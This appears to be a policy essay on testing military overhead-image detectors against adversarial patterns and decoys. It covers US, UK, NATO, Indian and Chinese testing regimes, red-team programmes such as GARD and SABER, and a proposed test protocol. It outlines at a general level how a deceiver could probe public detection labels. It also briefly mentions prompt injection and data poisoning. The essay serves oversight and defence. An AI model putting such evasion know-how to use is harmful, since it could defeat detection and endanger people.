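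With more users, more governments and armed groups could act on a wrong label, and some of them would have no analysts to catch it. Public labels also let a deceiver test its methods, which an army's secret detector does not. An air force could cover one parked aircraft with a pattern, leave the one next to it bare, and check the next published picture to see which of them the software had marked. This would work provided that the company's staff did not correct the labels by hand before publishing.

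The American response to MizarVision supports the view that governments can tolerate a lot of provocation. American officials believed that Chinese images had helped Iran wound American soldiers, and they responded with sanctions. In July Trump said he trusted Xi and Vladimir Putin to stay out of the conflict, contradicting Hegseth's testimony to Congress. China showed similar patience with Iran. On 30 July an Iranian strike badly damaged a Chinese company's building in Kuwait and killed a Nepalese driver, and four weeks later the Chinese embassy in Tehran was handing out scholarships to Iranian students. The reports do not say whether Iran meant to hit the building.

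A belligerent might show less restraint toward the satellites themselves. Villanueva (2026), in *When Commercial Satellites Become Wartime Intelligence*, explains that a commercial satellite or its ground station can become a lawful target if its use contributes effectively to military action and disabling it would bring a definite military advantage. Russian officials have warned that Western commercial satellites helping Ukraine could become targets, and the United States has said it would respond to attacks on its infrastructure.

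An attacker would first have to know whose satellite took the picture, and Moolenaar's letter shows how uncertain that can be. Moolenaar concluded that Airbus satellites were the most likely source of the Prince Sultan picture, partly because a simulation found that at least one of four could have photographed the base during two daily windows of about ten hours each. That shows little more than that Airbus had the opportunity. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told the Washington Post that he understood MizarVision to be buying many of its images from a Chinese constellation. If a country at war fired on a satellite or ground station on evidence like this, it could bring in a neutral country by mistake.

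Planet Labs, an American satellite company, said in April that it would withhold images of the war indefinitely. In late November, Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reported that the U.S. government had asked private companies to restrict images of the Middle East, for fear that Iran would use them to target American troops. The restrictions may protect soldiers, but journalists also use these images to investigate attacks on civilian buildings, as Villanueva points out and as the Washington Post did after the Minab strike. Without them, a government whose people have died in a strike has less evidence for judging whether the attacker made a mistake.

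## What do militaries test before they field these systems?

No government appears to have published a test of a fielded overhead detector against physical adversarial patterns. The strictest American testing rules apply to weapons and mostly do not cover software that only proposes targets. If a government killed foreigners by mistake, it could more easily prove the mistake by showing how it had tested its software.

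### The American directive

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It binds the Pentagon and the armed forces, although the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress. Developers must test any weapon with autonomous functions until they have enough confidence that it will work in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and use feasible countermeasures. A printed patch on a truck's roof is one such countermeasure, but the directive does not mention patches or any other specific attack.

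Under the directive, an autonomous weapon can, once activated, "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An armed drone whose software finds vehicles and points them out to the pilot is semi-autonomous, so its developers have to test it. Three senior officials must also approve each autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. Some autonomous weapons are exempt from this approval, including supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles.

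The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it probably doesn't cover the Maven Smart System, which shows targets to people but does not fire at them. The directive could therefore require testing a detector against countermeasures when it is installed in an armed drone, but not when the same detector only shows its results to an analyst. This would be reasonable if analysts reliably caught the detector's errors, but the evidence on human review gives little reason to expect that.

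CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes to close the gap by counting software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A platform that waits for someone to click "approve" would not qualify. But the paper also proposes that the directive cover any software agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which would include Maven. For overhead detectors, the choice between these two wordings matters more than anything else in the proposal. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions within the existing directive, because officials and commentators routinely confuse its categories.

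In a memorandum known as NSPM-11, issued on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to complete a revision by 3 September and conduct a review every year after that. Just Security still described the revision as pending in July. No replacement appears to be public, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. Congress may know more, since a law passed in 2023 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change.

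The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard that the Pentagon has never defined clearly. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained before the 2023 revision that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor uses the phrase "human in the loop". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official who overstated the rule in June, saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop".

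Outsiders also cannot tell how the reviews work in practice. The Pentagon did not answer months of questions about whether any weapon had gone through a review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress has since required annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but those reports go to its committees.

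### Test tools and research programmes

The CDAO, now the Super Intelligence Office, wrote guidance for testing all kinds of AI, including software that recommends targets. It covers separate tests of the model alone, the model inside a larger system, the people using it, and the whole system in operational conditions. The guidance is sensible, but programmes don't have to follow it. A December 2024 Pentagon manual on operational tests of AI-enabled systems is more binding, but mainly for programmes that the central test office oversees.

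The CDAO also paid for test software under a programme called JATIC, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability. One of its packages, HEART, builds on a library of attacks from IBM and can design adversarial patches against a detector. Another, NRTK, simulates the blur and loss of resolution caused by a different height, lens or sensor. A team could use them together to estimate how quickly a pattern loses its effect as the camera climbs. Both packages work on image files, though, and many published attacks that worked on edited images have failed when printed on sheets.

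DARPA's programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) ran from about 2020 to 2024 and included work on printed objects. Researchers at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, photographed printed patches in public places and released more than 1,000 of the photographs as a dataset called APRICOT. They found that software could learn to flag the patches, and Van Etten later found the same for edited satellite images. But the APRICOT photographs were taken at ground level, and GARD's overhead tests used simulated images.

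Its successor, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), began in 2025 and comes closer to what an army needs. DARPA wants a standing red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack AI-enabled ground and air systems that are within a few years of use. The team is meant to combine physical techniques with electronic warfare, hacking and adversarial attacks on the models.

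The table adds the NGA's accreditation of image models, the only public process known to have covered part of Maven.

| | Who tests | What they test | Against which attacks | After a failure | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Developers and military testers | Weapons with autonomous functions | Adapting adversaries, in general terms | Officials can refuse an autonomous weapon; no set consequence for a semi-autonomous one | None known |
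| NGA accreditation | NGA | Its own image models | Not published | Not published | Two models accredited, no scores |
| JATIC | Any team that chooses to | Image classifiers and detectors | Patches and pixel changes in image files | The team decides | None known for fielded models |
| GARD | Academic and company researchers | Public and research models | Digital attacks, and printed patches at ground level | Researchers revised the defence | Yes |
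| SABER | DARPA's red team | Ground and air systems close to fielding | Physical, electronic, cyber and adversarial | Not published | None known |

Only GARD has published results, and it did not test a fielded model. NGA's accreditation could fill part of the gap, but Feinberg moved the Maven platform out of NGA in 2026. Public statements do not make clear who now accredits the models behind it.

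### A smaller test office and a faster strategy

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office Congress created in 1983, independently judges whether the Pentagon's weapons work. By law, a major weapons programme cannot go beyond low-rate production until it has completed operational testing. The office reports the results to Congress, and these rules give it real power over aircraft and missile programmes.

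The production limit gives much less control over software. Congress decided in 2019 that programmes on a special software pathway would not count as major weapons programmes, and in March 2025 Hegseth made that pathway the default for the department's software. If the Maven platform uses that pathway, the production limit does not apply. The limit would suit software poorly anyway, because a platform can go from selected units to the whole Marine Corps without any additional production.

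In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 government staff to 46 and ended most of its contractor support, which he said would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. The budget request for fiscal year 2027 would cut its funding by another two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The services still run their own tests, but a service that has spent years buying a system has less reason than an independent office to look for a pattern that defeats it.

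The AI strategy that Hegseth issued in January 2026 applies to all the Pentagon's AI, including software that recommends targets. It tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It lists testing and certification among the possible obstacles to quick fielding, and sets up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by law. Most testing rules for targeting software are not fixed by law. Officials can depart from the CDAO's guidance without a waiver, and the board can waive the Pentagon's directives and manuals unless Congress writes them into statute.

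### What Congress has ordered and what it is debating

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to write a common framework for assessing AI models and until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. The act covers AI models in general, so it should apply to detectors that feed Maven, but it lets the Pentagon decide which attacks to include in the assessments.

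The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 would put the directive's review process into law and order the operational test office to check that systems work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", the Arms Control Association reports. The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The testing would be a large new job for an office that the administration wants to shrink by two thirds.

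Another provision would require systems to record the data and logic they use to select targets. With such records, Central Command could have answered when Airwars asked whether AI had selected the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

It is less clear how much of this would apply to software like Maven. NOTUS describes the testing rules as applying to fully autonomous weapons, while the requirement for human judgment would also cover attacks that people plan with AI. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) includes a section titled "Strategy and governance for adversarial artificial intelligence", which could mean attacks on American models or an enemy's use of its own models. Another section orders the Pentagon to widen its definition of a software vulnerability to include flaws in how models behave. Its examples are prompt injection, in which hidden text hijacks a language model,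 and data poisoning. A detector's weakness to a printed pattern would fit the definition equally well, but a reader who looked only at the examples could miss it.

None of these Senate provisions was law by the autumn. The House passed its own bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The Senate's 50 to 46 vote on taking up the committee's version fell short of what it needed, according to the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). On 18 September, POGO expected negotiators from the two chambers to start merging the House bill and the committee text. Five weeks later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) was still urging Congress to include AI guardrails. The House bill has its own sections on deputy directors for the test office and on regional test hubs, according to the text on Bill Sponsor.

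### Britain, NATO, India and China

Britain's policy covers more software than the American directive. Joint Service Publication 936, issued in November 2024, is binding within the Ministry of Defence and applies to AI whether or not it is part of a weapon, so it would cover a tool that only recommended targets. Projects must assess their risks, name accountable officials, and verify and test the system throughout its life, and the riskiest projects need more senior approval. The policy does not specify which attacks to test, and the ministry does not appear to have published test results for any targeting model.

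The policy's wording on human involvement is no more exact than the American wording. It requires "appropriate human oversight", while the ministry's wider doctrine uses the term "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website.

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including reliability, and its revised AI strategy of 2024 called for a network of test facilities across the alliance. The principles are political commitments, and each member tests its own systems. NATO has also bought its own version of the Maven Smart System. Its procurement agency announced in 2025 that the purchase took six months from stating the requirement to acquiring the system and was one of the fastest in the alliance's history. The announcement included no detection rates and no mention of tests against deception.

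In October 2024, India published Evaluating Trustworthy AI, a framework with guidelines for its armed forces. The defence research organisation DRDO developed it around five principles, including reliability and robustness, and safety and security. Officials presented it partly as a way to make systems resist enemy attacks. The framework covers all kinds of AI, so it should include recommendation software, but it is guidance, and India has not published results from using it.

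Much less is public about China. Its rules on testing military equipment, which took effect in February 2022, require performance trials, trials in combat-like conditions and assessment in service. These rules cover equipment generally, and China has not published a test standard specific to military AI. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed Chinese-language journal articles and found defence experts worried about their own military's testing, its data and the vulnerability of its AI to attack. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Military Science have studied physical attacks in detail, so China has the expertise for a serious test, but it is unknown whether its armed forces use it that way.

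### International commitments

The only binding international rule that bears on testing is Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal. Britain and China are parties to the protocol. The United States and India are not, though the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own policy. Lawyers disagree about whether software that recommends targets counts as a means of warfare. Even if it does, legal reviewers depend on others to measure how often the software errs.

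The broader political promises do cover recommendation software. A declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced similar language, but nobody checks whether the countries that sign any of these documents test their systems. Support for the summit documents has also shrunk. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, backed the first call to action at The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the document agreed in Seoul in 2024. At A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not.

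The United Nations talks in Geneva concern autonomous weapons, so they would leave out most of the software this debate is about. Governments there decide by consensus, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that they have not agreed on a definition of such weapons. In September 2025, 42 states issued a joint statement in favour of "meaningful human control", The Cove reports. China's proposed definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons covers only those that nobody can switch off once started. The expert group was due to finish its work in time for a review conference in November 2026, and no treaty on autonomous weapons is in force.

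### What an adequate test would include

None of these documents describes a test in enough detail to show whether a printed pattern would defeat a particular detector. One that could would need seven features:

1. Testers use the exact model in service, with its real confidence threshold, image resizing and tracking software. A public detector of the same family is no substitute, since patterns transfer so unevenly between models.
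2. They put printed sheets, camouflage, reflectors and decoys on real vehicles. Edited images can help to choose which designs to build.
3. They photograph the vehicles at every ground sample distance at which the military uses the detector, from different angles, by day and night, with each type of sensor.
4. They include plain objects of the same size as each pattern, because covering a vehicle can account for much of an attack's effect.
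5. A red team sees the results, changes its designs and tries again. It does this once with no access to the model and once with a stolen copy.
6. Working analysts review the output at operational speed, with realistic numbers of false boxes and with some vehicles that the software has missed. Other analysts search the same pictures unaided.
7. Testers repeat the important parts whenever engineers change the model, the sensor or the threshold.

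The fifth feature is easy to do badly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and two colleagues examined 13 published defences against adversarial attacks and broke them all, although most of the inventors had tried to test their defences against an attacker who adapts to them. People who want a defence to work tend to stop attacking it too soon, so a red team should answer to someone other than the programme manager.

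Testing every pattern in every condition would be expensive. If a detector finds 59 patterned vehicles out of 59, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the pattern hides fewer than one vehicle in twenty, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. Four image resolutions and three kinds of sensor make twelve conditions, so meeting that standard in each would take 708 independent trials for a single pattern. Testers could use edited images to find the conditions where the detector seems to perform worst and concentrate the physical trials there. They should also test a few conditions chosen at random, since edited images poorly predicted how well Du and colleagues' ground strips would work on a real street.

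A retest after an update can be smaller than the original test. If a detector used to find 90 per cent of a set of patterned vehicles, about 70 independent trials would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall to 80 per cent. Engineers could run the new model on stored sensor recordings overnight. But the recordings show only whether it resists old patterns, so the red team would still need to attack the new model occasionally.

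The next table compares the seven features with what is public about the regimes that come closest.

| Feature | Directive 3000.09 | JATIC tools | SABER plans | Britain's JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model in service | Yes, if part of a weapon | If the team chooses | Systems close to fielding | Yes |
| Physical objects | Not specified | No | Yes | Not specified |
| Full range of heights and sensors | Realistic conditions, no list | Simulated | Not published | Intended conditions, no list |
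| Size-matched controls | Not specified | Possible | Not published | Not specified |
| Adapting opponent | Yes, in general terms | Only if testers redesign the attack | Yes | Not specified |
| Human reviewers | Training and clear displays | No | Not published | Yes, in general terms |
| Retesting after updates | Yes | Easy to repeat | Not published | Yes |

Directive 3000.09 requires testers to check that software changes have not damaged safety features. It also requires a new senior review if an autonomous weapon's algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. These requirements make the directive stronger than its critics sometimes acknowledge. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised version an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons, mainly on ethical, legal and security grounds. For overhead detectors, the bigger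 problem is that the useful requirements cover only the weapon itself. The British policy has a wider scope but is less specific about the enemy.

SABER is the most promising of the four on paper, but it is a research programme with no authority to hold back a system that its red team defeats. Britain's policy and the American directive give officials that authority, but neither sets a failure rate at which they must use it.

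None of these testing regimes includes size-matched controls, which would be the cheapest improvement. A team that has already paid for an aircraft, a test range and a set of trucks would only need to add some plain boards.

### The case for fielding faster

People who want to field these systems faster generally argue that slow approval produces worse software, not that testing is useless. Pierson writes that approval processes freeze models, so the version in service falls behind the enemy's latest equipment and camouflage. Secrecy rules often keep developers from the images they would need for retraining. She also thinks that agencies hold AI to a higher standard than human analysts, expecting it to be accurate, explainable and resistant to manipulation all at once.

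The other half of the argument is that rivals are moving quickly. According to CSIS, Russia already fields fully autonomous drones in Ukraine and learns from every engagement, and the United States "cannot match that learning rate by deliberating". Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy can be outdated six months after it is written. On 30 September Hegseth announced a new four-star Autonomous Warfare Command, intended to get around a procurement system that lags behind technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). The Pentagon group that buys autonomous systems started with $225 million in late 2025, and the request for fiscal year 2027 was about $54 billion.

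It is harder to design an adversarial pattern against a model that engineers update every few weeks than against one that stays the same for two years. It is also fair to compare the detector with human analysts, so an adequate test needs analysts working without the software. If the detector finds more launchers than the analysts do, even when some launchers carry adversarial patterns, that is a strong argument for fielding it.

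However, learning from use works only for errors that users notice. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the directive, told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. Commanders have good reason to reject a missile that misses, but when a detector overlooks a launcher, they see no error to report. Only a test with vehicles in known places can measure how often a detector overlooks them.

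Pierson agrees that engineers must validate the output of target-identification models across sensors, conditions and time. She also writes that models trained on a fixed set of images go out of date as adversaries use deception. She objects to approval that freezes a model and prevents rapid updates, but frequent retesting would answer much of that objection.

Human review also has a drawback as a substitute for testing. Shaza Arif, writing in 2025 on The Forge, an Australian defence website, calls it one of the main ways to limit adversarial attacks, but notes that it loses some of the speed for which armies buy the software. She recommends including such attacks in war games and using independent kinds of sensor, so that one deception does not disable everything.

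CSIS wants the military to experiment with autonomy in its own training exercises, which would be a good place to start testing physical attacks. The exercises already include vehicles, drones, analysts and detectors, and the controllers know where every truck is. They could give one unit printed sheets, another plain boards and a third nothing, then compare the software's detections with what was on the ground. The extra cost would be small, and the results would be available before the next software update.

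Engineers could also keep the previous model running beside the new one for a while after each update and send any truck that only one of them finds to an analyst. A pattern designed against one version might not work on the other. This would slow the analysts a little, but the new model could enter service while the physical tests continued.
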